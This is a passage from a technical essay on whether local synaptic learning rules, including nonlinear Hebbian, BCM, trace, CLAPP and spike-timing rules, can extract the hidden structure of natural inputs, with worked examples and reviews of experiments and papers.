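Here f combines how the neuron's output depends on its total input with how plasticity depends on that output. If f is a straight line, this is the plain Hebbian rule. If f(u) = u³, doubling the neuron's total input makes the synapses change eight times as much, so rare, strong responses dominate learning.

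Let F be the function whose slope is f. The average weight change is then the gradient of the average of F(w·x), so the rule moves the weights towards values that maximise this average. For f(u) = u, F is u²/2, so the neuron maximises variance and finds the first principal component. For f(u) = u³, F is u⁴/4, so on whitened inputs the neuron maximises kurtosis. As with the plain rule, something has to limit the length of the weight vector.

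In the example with x₃ = x₁x₂, the rule with f(u) = u² changes the first weight by an average amount proportional to 2w₂w₃, and the changes in the other two weights have the same form. If the length of the weight vector stays at 1, the weights can settle at (1, 1, 1)/√3. The neuron's total input is then 1.73 for the pattern (1, 1, 1) and −0.58 for each of the other three, so the neuron detects that pattern. Different starting weights can make it detect any of the other patterns instead. Oja's rule would leave the direction of the weights unchanged, as it does for any whitened input.

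Brito and Gerstner used five common versions of f to score candidate receptive fields on whitened patches of natural images. Localised, oriented receptive fields scored highest with all five. They then let neurons learn with a wider set of curves for f, and most of these also produced localised, oriented receptive fields. Reversing the sign of a suitable curve made the neuron learn a random-looking pattern. Straight lines and symmetric curves, where f(u) = f(−u), did not work. On recordings of speech, the same approach produced receptive fields confined to a narrow range of frequencies and times.

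Oja's rule is itself one of the suitable rules when it is applied to a neuron that stays silent until its input passes a threshold. Brito and Gerstner showed that this combination is mathematically equivalent to sparse coding with a single neuron. Oja's rule finds principal components only when the neuron is linear.

These results strengthen premise 1, since the statistics of the input largely determine what the neuron learns even if the details of the rule vary. They also make it harder to infer the learning rule from a receptive field. Oriented filters in V1 are consistent with so many rules that they don't show which one the cortex uses, or even whether its goal is to maximise sparseness.

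### The BCM rule

The best-known nonlinear Hebbian rule is older than sparse coding. Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed it in 1982, and it has their initials:

Δw = ηxy(y − θ), with θ = ⟨y²⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over recent activity. When an input is active, its synapse strengthens if the output y is above the threshold θ and weakens if y is positive but below θ. As the neuron becomes more active, θ rises faster than the activity does, because it follows the square of the activity. This makes further strengthening harder and keeps the weights from growing without limit.

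The threshold also makes the neuron selective. Suppose a linear neuron receives two patterns equally often, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and responds to them with activities a and b. The threshold is then (a² + b²)/2. If both responses are 1, the threshold is also 1 and the average weights do not change, but this state is unstable. If a rises slightly above 1 and b falls slightly below 1, the synapse that produces a strengthens and the one that produces b weakens, until the neuron responds to the first pattern with an activity of 2 and to the second with 0.

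### Correlations that mislead a neuron

Most simulations of nonlinear Hebbian learning whiten the images exactly before they reach the neuron, which the brain probably does not do. When Brito and Gerstner used only approximately whitened images, small networks learned receptive fields that spread over most of the patch, like principal components, because second-order structure dominated learning wherever it was present. A network of 1,000 neurons did better because inhibition between its neurons pushed them away from the components they would all otherwise have learned.

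De Brito and Gerstner later found a way for a single neuron to avoid the problem. In *Learning what matters* (2024), they simulated a neuron with three groups of 20 inputs. One group shared a sparse signal that switched on for 100 milliseconds at irregular intervals. Another shared a Gaussian signal 1.2 times as strong, representing activity from elsewhere in the brain, and the third carried independent noise. Oja's rule and a nonlinear Hebbian rule with the same kind of decay both learned the Gaussian signal, while the BCM rule learned the sparse signal.

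An example with two inputs and a cubic rule shows why. Let the first input be the sparse source from earlier, with a variance of 1 and an average fourth power of 4, and let the second be Gaussian noise with variance v. Suppose the neuron already responds mainly to the sparse source, so its weights are close to (1, 0). Relative to its current size, the first weight grows at a rate of 4 and the second at 3v. If v is greater than 4/3, the weight on the noise grows faster and the neuron drifts away from the source. This happens, for example, when the noise has 1.2 times the standard deviation of the source, which gives v = 1.44. Decay in proportion to each weight does not prevent this, because it lowers both relative rates by the same amount.

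Now subtract a depression term proportional to the product of input and output, so that the rule becomes

Δw = η(xy³ − hxy)

On average, the depression term contributes −hCw, which is the plain Hebbian rule with its sign reversed. It reduces the first growth rate by h and the second by hv. At equilibrium the first weight doesn't change, so h must be 4. The second rate is then 3v − 4v = −v, which is negative however strong the noise is, so any small weight on the noise shrinks back to zero.

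The BCM rule has the same form but strengthens synapses in proportion to y² instead of y³. Multiplying it out gives xy² − θxy, so the sliding threshold θ sets the strength of the depression. As the weights settle, the threshold reaches the value that cancels the second-order part. De Brito and Gerstner proved that a family of such rules climbs towards a maximum of the average of (y/σ)ᵖ, where σ is the root-mean-square size of the output and p is greater than 2. Invertible linear mixing of the inputs doesn't change the available maxima of this quantity, so the neuron finds the features it could have found in a whitened input, without a separate circuit to whiten it.

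They also tested a network of 64 spiking neurons on patches of natural images without whitening. With the depression term, the neurons developed localised receptive fields even without inhibition. When the researchers replaced the term with decay proportional to the weights, every neuron learned a receptive field that covered the whole patch. An earlier model, in *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, combined several forms of plasticity and also learned an oriented filter, but from preprocessed natural images.

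The proof requires a neuron whose output is linear, or linear above zero. The original BCM model had an S-shaped output curve, for which the cancellation is only partial. The proof also assumes that the neuron subtracts the mean of each input and that the threshold adapts faster than the weights. De Brito and Gerstner say it is unclear whether real neurons have a mechanism fast enough for this. The evidence that cortical synapses have the required kind of depression is also indirect, since it comes from the models that best fit recordings.

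If cortical synapses do learn this way, Nellessen and Kirchner's argument needs a different middle step. In their derivation, a neuron's weights reflect the covariance matrix of its inputs. Under a BCM-type rule, the environment's statistics still determine the weights, but the neuron discounts the covariance matrix and learns the remaining structure. This could help the natural abstraction hypothesis, because higher-order structure can reveal independent hidden causes even when the covariance matrix does not.

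### The cost in learning time

A neuron with many inputs learns higher-order structure slowly. In *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, Brito (2026) analysed a nonlinear Hebbian neuron with N whitened inputs that contain K sparse features. The weight vector has length 1 and starts in a random direction. Its overlap with a feature is the cosine of the angle between them, so an overlap of 0 means they are at right angles and an overlap of 1 means the neuron has learned the feature.

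In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything. The overlap with the closest feature starts at about

d₀ ≈ √(2 log K / N)

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 features, this is about 0.12, an angle of 83°. With 10,000 of each, it is about 0.04, or 88°. Adding features makes it only very slightly easier to start near one of them, because the value depends on K through its logarithm.

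When the overlap d is small, the neuron's total input is a sum of many small contributions, which is close to Gaussian whatever the features look like. The rule therefore has little non-Gaussian signal to learn from. The average push towards a feature is proportional to d³ if the feature's distribution is symmetric and d² if it is asymmetric. Halving the overlap makes the push eight times weaker in the symmetric case and four times weaker in the asymmetric case, while the random fluctuations from each sample stay about the same size.

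A larger learning rate would not solve this. Every step also adds noise in all N directions, and this noise turns the weight vector away from the feature. Even with the best learning rate, the average progress per step is proportional to μ²/(Nd), where μ is the push. Adding up the number of steps from d₀ onwards gives a learning time T of

T ∝ N³/(log K)² for symmetric features

T ∝ N²/log K for asymmetric features

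If the number of features stays the same, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the learning time by eight or four. Increasing both inputs and features from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 560 or 75. In Brito's simulations of the asymmetric case, learning times followed the predicted curve.

Cortical neurons have roughly 1,000 to 10,000 input synapses. The usual explanation for this limit is that connections take up space. Brito argues that learning time would limit neurons to thousands of synapses even with unlimited space. The scaling law makes such a limit plausible, but calculating it would require two quantities that Brito does not estimate: how many useful samples a neuron receives during development and how strongly non-Gaussian its inputs are. The law does show an advantage to giving each neuron inputs from only a small part of the scene, as both the visual pathway and many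 artificial networks do, so the wiring would be part of what makes learning feasible.

The symmetric result has a precedent in Rattray's *Stochastic Trapping in a Solvable Model of On-line Independent Component Analysis*, which found that a Hebbian form of ICA typically needs on the order of N³ steps to find one non-Gaussian source among many Gaussian ones. If the learning rate is too high, the weights stay trapped near their starting point. A follow-up, *Statistical Dynamics of On-line Independent Component Analysis*, found that learning takes on the order of N² or N³ steps, depending on the details, whereas the learning time of some other learning rules grows only in proportion to N.

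Calculations based on the idealised features in these models could considerably overestimate how long a neuron in the visual system would take to learn. Ricci and colleagues showed that, on their synthetic data, a standard step-by-step learning method needs about N³ samples and FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs about N⁴. On patches of photographs, however, FastICA began to find a non-Gaussian direction with only 2N² samples, which they attribute to the strong non-Gaussian structure of photographs.

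### What people learn from scenes of shapes

Psychologists have tested whether people pick up structure beyond pairwise correlations. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes the basic method, which comes from József Fiser and Richard Aslin. Adults looked at a series of scenes without being given a task. The scenes drew on 12 unfamiliar shapes, which the experimenters had grouped into six pairs without telling the viewers. Each scene showed three pairs, in varying positions on a grid of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 squares. Each pair appeared in half of the scenes, and its two shapes always appeared together. Viewers became sensitive to how often single shapes appeared and to several statistics of their combinations.

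A learner that stores only correlations could do much of this. If all combinations of three pairs are equally common, two shapes from the same pair appear together in 50% of scenes, and two shapes from different pairs in only 20%, so a table of pairwise frequencies is enough to recover the six pairs.

*Bayesian learning of visual chunks by human observers* (Orbán, Fiser, Aslin and Lengyel, 2008) compares this kind of associative learner with an ideal Bayesian learner. The Bayesian model treats a scene as a combination of chunks, which are groups of shapes that tend to occur as a unit. It compares possible sets of chunks and keeps only the chunks needed to explain the scenes. The model reproduced a large set of earlier results, but those results could not rule out associative learning. The decisive experiment therefore used scenes in which pairwise statistics held no information relevant to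 the test, and people still performed well above chance.

An example with four shapes shows how such scenes are possible. In one set of scenes, the number of shapes present is always even (none, any two, or all four), and the eight possible combinations are equally common. In another set, the number is always odd (any one or any three), and the eight possible combinations are again equally common.

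| | Even set | Odd set |
|---|---|---|
| A given shape is present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A given pair is present | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A given group of three is present | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All four are present | 1/8 | 0 |

A learner that remembers only how often each shape and each pair appeared would have the same counts after either set. It would have no reason to treat a scene with all four shapes as more familiar after the even set than after the odd one, so it could only guess. When people succeed on a test where pairwise statistics don't help, they must have remembered something else about the scenes.

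This is evidence that the covariance matrix doesn't fully describe what people learn. It is weaker evidence against local learning rules, because a nonlinear rule can respond to combinations of three or more inputs, as the neuron that detected the pattern (1, 1, 1) did. The experiment also measured people's choices, which many brain mechanisms could produce.

Other experiments favour pairwise learning. *Chunking or not chunking?* reviews work in which Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler played people an artificial language of three-syllable words. They had made each word by changing one syllable of a "phantom word" that never occurred in the speech. If the phantom word is ABC, the language might contain ABX, YBC and AZC, so that every pair of syllables in the phantom word is familiar but the whole is not. Listeners did not prefer the real words to the phantom words, however long they had listened.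 They even preferred phantom words to sequences that had occurred in the speech but straddled the boundary between two words. A learner that stores whole chunks should have preferred the sequences it had heard.

*Chunking or not chunking?* also describes a study by Giroux and Rey that supports chunking instead. Adults listened to an artificial language for 2 or 10 minutes. After 10 minutes they recognised whole words better than fragments that crossed a word boundary, and longer exposure did not improve their recognition of the fragments. A chunking model had predicted this pattern, but a network that learns to predict the next syllable had not.

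The learning can also be hard to detect. In one experiment in *Statistically defined visual chunks engage object-based attention*, viewers saw twice as many scenes as in Fiser and Aslin's classic study, but in short blocks separated by a search task. Their overall score on the familiarity test did not differ significantly from chance. Even so, the hidden groups of shapes affected how they searched, and the effect was larger in viewers who did better on the test.

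An associative account can also accommodate the result of Orbán and colleagues by adding a layer. Suppose some neurons already respond to particular pairs of shapes. The correlation between such a neuron and a neuron for a third shape depends on how often all three shapes appear together, so a purely pairwise rule in the next layer can learn a three-way regularity. In the example with x₃ = x₁x₂, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ has a correlation of 1 with x₃. The earlier layer must already represent the right combinations, either learned or present from the start.

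## Learning objects and categories with local rules

Two photographs of the same tree, taken a step apart, can differ in almost every pixel, while photographs of a tree and a lamp post against the same sky may match in most pixels. A neuron that responds to trees therefore can't rely on a fixed weighting of pixels. Brains and artificial networks both use a hierarchy, in which each layer combines features from the layer below into features that depend less on position, size and lighting. Most of the rules described so far train a single layer, but premise 4 depends on features from near the top of the hierarchy.

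### The credit assignment problem

The smallest deep network has an input x, a hidden neuron with activity h = w₁x, and an output y = w₂h. If the output should have been t, the error is ½(y − t)², and its slope with respect to the first weight is

(y − t)w₂x

Backpropagation changes w₁ in proportion to this slope, with the sign reversed. Both x and h are available at the first synapse, but the formula also contains the output error and the weight of another synapse.

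Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 1 and t = 2. The output is 1 if w₂ = 1 and −1 if w₂ = −1. Both are too low, but w₁ should increase in the first case and decrease in the second. The activities on either side of the first synapse, x and h, are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only x and h can change w₁ correctly in both. Working out how much each synapse contributed to the final result is called the credit assignment problem.

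Backpropagation trains a network by sending the error back through it, multiplied at each step by the forward weights. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that brains do this. Feedback connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones, a global error signal would have to travel back through the network, and the forward and backward passes would have to happen at separate times. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that real circuits run continuously, without clearly separate phases for responding and learning.

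A local rule can avoid the problem by giving each layer its own goal, but features that serve this goal may be of little use to later layers. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) measured this drawback in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, using a very small task. They took a single row of pixels from images of handwritten digits and reversed the sign of random examples so that no linear method could classify them. A computer then searched for learning rules for a three-layer network in which each layer could use signals from itself and the next layer.

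The discovered rules reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer kept its random weights. Fixing the first layer to the principal components of the images, which Sanger's rule would learn, gave 68%, and using independent components gave 65%. Rules that could use only a layer's own signals did clearly worse at classification but were competitive at reconstructing the input. This makes sense because the input contains the information needed to reconstruct it, while the labels enter only at the top layer.

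Correlations can also make a neuron respond to the wrong part of an image. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) attributes to this the fact that its Hebbian-type network still performs worse than backpropagation. Many digits share the pixels at the centre of the image, but the pixels at the digits' borders are more useful for telling them apart.

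### Learning from successive views

Views that follow one another usually show the same object, so a neuron could learn to group them by their timing, without labels. To test whether brains use this cue, researchers have altered the timing of what young animals see.

In 1991 Földiák proposed a Hebbian rule that keeps a short memory, or trace, of the neuron's recent activity:

ȳ(t) = (1 − δ)ȳ(t − 1) + δy(t)

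Δw = ηȳ(t)(x(t) − w)

The trace ȳ is a running average of the output, and δ sets how quickly it fades. Any input that is active while the trace is high gains strength, even if the neuron didn't respond to that input.

For example, suppose input A signals a bar on the left and input B a bar on the right. The two are never active together. A neuron with δ = 0.5 starts with weights (1, 0), so it responds only to A. When the bar appears on the left, the output is 1 and the trace rises from 0 to 0.5. When the bar moves to the right, the output falls to 0 but the trace falls only to 0.25. The synapse from B therefore strengthens by 0.25η, and the one from A weakens by the same amount. After many sweeps in both directions, the weights settle near (0.5, 0.5) and the neuron responds to the bar in either place. Without the trace (δ = 1), the weights would stay at (1, 0).

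Földiák's simulation had four competing neurons, which received input from built-in detectors for lines of four orientations at many positions. After training on lines that swept across the scene, each neuron responded to one orientation at any position.

Edmund Rolls and colleagues later built VisNet, a model that stacks layers trained with trace learning. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes a descendant of VisNet that learns its features from raw pixels by local plasticity and never uses labels to change a weight. Labels still influenced the result, because its developers used accuracy on labelled images to choose settings such as the number of memory slots.

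In 2002, Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski turned the same idea into an optimisation problem called slow feature analysis. It finds the output that changes least from one moment to the next, measured by the average of (y(t) − y(t − 1))². The output must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, because otherwise a constant output would be the best solution. Each further feature must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the features are linear, the method whitens the input and takes the direction in which the differences between successive frames have the least variance. To find nonlinear features, it adds products of the inputs, such as x₁x₂, and applies the same steps.

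Differences in how slowly signals change can make it possible to separate them when still images are not enough. Suppose two independent Gaussian signals each have a variance of 1, but the correlation between successive values is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. No method could separate these signals from individual frames. The average squared change is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 for the slow signal and 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 for the fast one. Mixing them in equal parts gives 0.6, and every other mixture also changes faster than the slow signal alone, so their timing identifies them.

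But slow features are not always the important ones. Daylight, for example, changes more slowly than most objects come and go. And a rule that links all successive views will sometimes link views of different objects, as when someone looks from a tree to a car.

### Local prediction in deep networks

Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2021), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, used gaze shifts as a source of information. In their rule, known as CLAPP, each neuron receives a prediction d through extra connections onto its dendrites, the branches that collect its input. For an active neuron, the rule is roughly

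Δw = ηγdx

where γ is a signal broadcast to the whole layer. While the gaze rests on one object, γ is +1, and learning brings the layer's activity closer to the prediction. After a gaze shift, γ is −1, and learning pushes them apart. Once the layer tells the two situations apart by a wide enough margin, γ is 0 and learning stops. Every signal in the rule is available at the synapse, and no error passes between layers. Illing and colleagues found that the rule built hierarchical representations of images, speech and video.

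Manu Srinath Halvagal and Friedemann Zenke's rule makes successive responses similar without contrasting different objects. This would normally lead to collapse, where neurons give the same response to everything, but a Hebbian term prevents it by increasing the variance of the responses. Zenke Lab's *Hebbian plasticity could be the brain's trick to make self-supervised learning work* (2022) notes that the rule generalises BCM theory and, applied one layer at a time, makes objects easier to tell apart in deep networks. The work came out as a journal article in 2023.

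Both rules still performed worse than backpropagation with the same goal at the top of the network. Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?* that the local changes are identical to those of backpropagation if every layer is linear and only rotates the activity it receives. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the similarity of two activity patterns is the same in every layer, and a change that improves the comparison in one layer improves it equally at the top. The match gets worse if the network is nonlinear or the weights are not pure rotations, particularly in early layers.

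Their remedy for networks whose layers get narrower is to send feedback from the top layer directly to each lower one, arranged by position in the image. With these changes, CLAPP matched a comparable network trained end to end by backpropagation on the image datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Both networks were self-supervised, meaning that they learned their features from unlabelled images. This is probably the strongest result so far for a local rule in a deep network, although it requires feedback connections with a suitable structure.

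CIFAR-10, the most common of these benchmarks, consists of small colour photographs in ten categories. In *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025) trained three layers with Hebbian learning and competition between neurons, then added a classifier trained by backpropagation. This small network reached 75.2% accuracy, as did the same network trained end to end by backpropagation, after 20 passes through the data.

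Widening a network also helps layer-by-layer training. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained one layer at a time and froze it before adding the next. In narrow networks, this was clearly worse than training all the layers together (end-to-end). In a four-layer network with 32 times the standard width, an example layer-by-layer run reached 78.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a peak of 77.43% for end-to-end training. With eight layers, end-to-end training peaked higher even in the widest networks. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that the benefit of width might explain why brains have wide, shallow networks. However, their learning rule was not local, because each layer learned from errors passed back through a temporary two-layer network attached to its output.

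The evidence is weaker for larger images. On ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* cut a large network into four separately trained blocks and reached 70.48% accuracy, against 71.57% for the network trained as a whole. But each block contained many layers and used backpropagation internally. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a review from August 2026, found no published case of a strictly local rule matching backpropagation on the full ImageNet task, or in a large language model with comparable computing power.

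Some local rules that score well learn from labels as well as from the environment. *Local Synaptic Rules Can Implement a SIGReg Gradient Without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that several earlier methods with high accuracy on handwritten digits used labels in every weight change.

Artificial data can show more clearly when stacking local rules should work. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a category generates a few high-level features, each of these generates lower-level ones, and so on down to the visible input. Delrocq, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested local rules on this model in *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data*. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), CLAPP needed about as many examples as backpropagation to learn the hierarchy, but it had information about context that the original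 CLAPP rule does not use. If the model makes every input equally likely, the inputs contain no correlations, so a self-supervised learner cannot infer the hierarchy from them.

### Principal components in every layer

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested how much a deep network could achieve with principal components. Each of the network's 11 layers first applies nine fixed wavelet filters to every feature from the layer below. Eight respond to edges at different orientations, and the ninth blurs its input. For the edge filters, the network keeps the strength of the response but not its phase, which depends on the edge's exact position.

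The layer then combines the filter outputs with learned weights. The researchers averaged each output over the whole image, computed the covariance matrix across 10,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and used its leading eigenvectors as the weights. They then did the same for the next layer. The first layer has 27 filter outputs (three colour channels times nine filters), while the largest layers have 4,608 (512 features times nine filters), which the learned weights reduce to 512.

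In this network, the strength of an edge response is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so the covariances between these strengths can reflect higher-order structure in the image. Stacking principal component analysis without a nonlinearity would achieve little, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the features, the researchers took the 50 highest-variance features in the last layer and found the photographs that drove each one to its highest and lowest values. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme and chose which of two other groups matched them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

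| Network | Accuracy of participants |
|---|---|
| Principal components in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Fully supervised, about a million labelled images | 96% |

Participants also tended to respond faster to features that vary more across natural images (a rank correlation of 0.37 between a feature's position in the variance order and reaction time). But the test is easier than finding a concept, because people can separate two extreme groups by texture or general shape even if neither group corresponds to a word like "tree".

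Passi and colleagues also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. For each layer of the network, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicted the response at each point in the brain from the network's features, then tested it on about 1,000 held-out photographs. They concentrated on the high-level part of the ventral stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects.

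With only 1,000 training images, the unsupervised network predicted these responses much better than the untrained one. The comparison with an untrained network is important because such a network can sometimes match brain activity better than one trained by backpropagation, as *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* found for V1.

Further training with labels improved the predictions from the sixth layer onwards. Unsupervised learning followed by training with labels clearly beat ordinary supervised training on the same 1,000 images, but the two were about equal with 10,000. The researchers conclude that unsupervised learning alone is not enough to classify images or predict brain responses well. It did provide useful early layers, since classification accuracy fell only slightly when they froze the first five and trained only the rest with labels.

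Much of this network was built in. The wavelets supply edge detectors that it would otherwise have to learn. Weight sharing applies the same learned weights at every position, so whatever the network learns about one part of an image applies everywhere else. A real synapse would have to acquire the same weight as its counterparts across the visual field, by receiving similar input or by some other means.

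The learning was also offline. A computer collected the responses to all the images, calculated the eigenvectors at once and then moved on to the next layer. The calculation is local to a layer because it needs only the statistics of that layer's input, but it isn't local to a synapse. Networks with Hebbian and anti-Hebbian connections could find the same subspace, but they would generally settle on different directions within it. Since the next layer applies a nonlinear step to each feature separately, this could change what all the later layers learn. The study therefore shows that the statistics contain useful high-level features, but it doesn't show that synapses can extract them.

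### Strengthening the wrong response

A Hebbian synapse strengthens whatever response occurs, right or wrong. McClelland, in *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning*, argues that this might explain some surprising failures of human learning. One example involves VC, a patient with severe amnesia after damage to the inner part of his temporal lobes. He heard 40 sentences with unlikely endings, eight times each. For half of them, he listened, repeated the sentence and rated how meaningful it was. For the other half, he had to suggest his own ending before hearing the correct one.

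Two minutes later, he correctly completed 45% of the sentences he had only heard, 15% of those where he had guessed the ending, and 5% of those he had never studied. A Hebbian account predicts the lower score after guessing, because each wrong guess strengthens the connections that produced it. People with an intact memory can often recall the right ending when asked, so the same procedure does them less harm.

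The other example is Japanese adults who can't distinguish the English sounds /r/ and /l/. If both sounds evoke the same perception, Hebbian learning strengthens that link each time a listener hears them, so more exposure makes the problem worse. McClelland and his collaborators therefore exaggerated the difference until listeners could hear it, then gradually reduced it. All eight people trained this way improved within three 20-minute sessions, without being told whether their answers were right. A group that practised with unexaggerated sounds improved no more than people who had no training.

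Feedback complicated this picture. When listeners learned after each answer whether it was correct, both methods worked, and the group with the unexaggerated sounds learned fastest. A purely Hebbian rule can't explain this, because it takes no account of whether a response was right. McClelland considers multiplying the Hebbian change by a reward signal R:

Δw = ηRy(x − w)

R is moderately positive without feedback, rises after a correct answer, and falls or becomes negative after a wrong one.

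These experiments measured behaviour, so they can't show which synapses changed or how. But if McClelland is right, the same English sounds reinforce one category in some listeners and two in others. What a learner learns from its environment would then depend on the categories it already has, which would be a problem for premise 5.

### When the data do not determine the latent variables

A perfect learning procedure can also fail to find the hidden causes of its input. As the previous section described, rotation makes two Gaussian sources impossible to identify from linear mixtures. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the same problem affects independent continuous variables with any distribution. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that any set of two or more such variables has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which each new variable depends on all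 the old ones. Any of these sets could have produced the same observations.

For example, a tree's height and the brightness of the light might be independent, with each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. We can rescale both to follow the same bell curve, rotate the pair by 45°, and rescale the results to be evenly spread between 0 and 1. The two new variables are also independent, but each combines height with brightness. Every step is reversible, so no information is lost, and the images are unchanged. We therefore have no reason, from the images alone, to prefer height and brightness to the two mixtures.

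Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

Real learners may still succeed despite the theorem, because they prefer some solutions to others. A brain or an artificial network may favour height and brightness because they are simpler for it to represent. But then two learners agree because they share a preference as well as an environment, and Nellessen and Kirchner would have to explain why other learners have that preference too.

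The order of observations in time can supply some of the missing information. Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2017 that a learner can recover the latent variables, up to their order and a reversible change of scale for each, if the variables are independent of one another and each depends on its own recent past in a sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian way. The observations must also contain enough information to determine the variables. Their method trains a network to distinguish pairs of successive observations from pairs with shuffled times.

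A 2019 theorem by Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner shows that any additional observed variable, such as a label or an accompanying sound, can serve the same purpose. The latent variables must be independent once this extra variable is known, and its values must change their distributions in enough different ways. For n latent variables, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 suitable values, so ten would need at least 21.

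Natural scenes may meet some of these conditions. In 2021 David Klindt and colleagues found that the positions and sizes of objects in natural videos usually change only slightly, with occasional large jumps. They proved that such changes can make latent variables identifiable. The assumption that the variables are independent is harder to defend, since a tree's height is related to its width, its age and the kind of place where it grows. Also, when one object hides another, the image no longer determines all the variables.

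Like Hyvärinen and Morioka's method, CLAPP learns by distinguishing views that belong together from views that don't. But their theorems assume unlimited data and a single flexible network that reaches the best possible solution, so they don't guarantee that a stack of layers, each learning by a local rule, will find the same variables.

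## How synapses in the brain actually change

The learning rules described so far are mathematical proposals. Premise 2 is that synapses in the cortex follow such rules. Testing it requires controlling the activity of real neurons and measuring how the connections between them change. Most of these measurements come from slices of brain tissue, where conditions differ from those in a living brain in ways that affect the results.

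### Measuring a change at a synapse

In a slice experiment, researchers cut a thin section of a rodent's brain and keep it alive in a salt solution. They stimulate incoming axons with an electrode and record the resulting current or voltage in a receiving neuron through a fine glass pipette. They use the size of this response to measure synaptic strength. After a baseline period, they apply a particular pattern of stimulation, then return to occasional test pulses. A response that is still larger than at baseline about an hour later counts as long-term potentiation, and one that is still smaller counts as long-term depression.

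One common stimulation pattern is 100 pulses per second for one second, repeated several times. This reliably produces large synaptic changes, but in *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, Piette, Gervasi and Venance (2023) consider it artificial in most conditions because few neurons ever receive such fast and regular input.

At many excitatory synapses, calcium entering the receiving cell controls the change in synaptic strength. Much of it comes through the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only when the sending cell has released its transmitter, glutamate, and the receiving cell is already active enough to expel a magnesium ion that blocks the channel. The receptor therefore detects joint activity, which a Hebbian rule requires.

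*Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) reviews evidence that a large influx of calcium activates enzymes that strengthen the synapse, while a smaller influx activates enzymes that weaken it. A chemical that soaks up calcium in the receiving cell prevents both changes. But the amount of calcium doesn't fully determine the outcome, since in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex the same rise can lead to either change. Some forms of weakening also use a messenger that travels backwards across the synapse and makes the sending cell release less transmitter. All of these signals are available at the synapse, so the mechanisms are local.

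### The order of spikes

In the 1990s, researchers began to pair single spikes in the two cells at controlled intervals. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo, for example, used 60 pairings at one per second in cultured hippocampal neurons. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired shortly before the receiving cell and weakened if the order was reversed. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and modellers often write it as

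Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

where Δt is the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's spike. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a pair of spikes 10 milliseconds apart has 61% of the effect of a nearly simultaneous pair, and a pair 60 milliseconds apart has 5%.

This rule can detect correlations. If the two cells fire independently at rates r₁ and r₂, every interval between their spikes is equally likely, and the average change per second is r₁r₂τ(A₊ − A₋). This is zero when A₊ and A₋ are equal, however fast the cells fire. The synapse then changes on average only if one cell's spikes tend to come before or after the other's, so average activity alone, which can distort what a plain Hebbian neuron learns, causes no net change.

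However, connections that follow this rule also depend on which cell tends to fire first, so they don't copy the covariance matrix. Suppose two cells connect to each other, and cell A usually fires 10 milliseconds before cell B. The connection from A to B strengthens and the one from B to A weakens. A covariance matrix has the same entry for A with B as for B with A, so it can't describe this difference. Nellessen and Kirchner's result that the connections in a layer mirror the covariance matrix therefore doesn't hold for synapses that follow this rule.

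The direction of the effect varies between synapses. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) studied connections from the cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in slices from rats. They paired firing in the sending and receiving cells 100 times, once per second. The response rose to 131% of baseline when the receiving cell fired about 13 milliseconds first, and fell to 74% when the sending cell fired about 23 milliseconds first. These effects are the reverse of the usual pattern, and the researchers point out that drugs that block inhibition can reverse them again. They found no lasting change when the cells fired 40 milliseconds or more apart, in either order.

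### Firing rate and irregular activity

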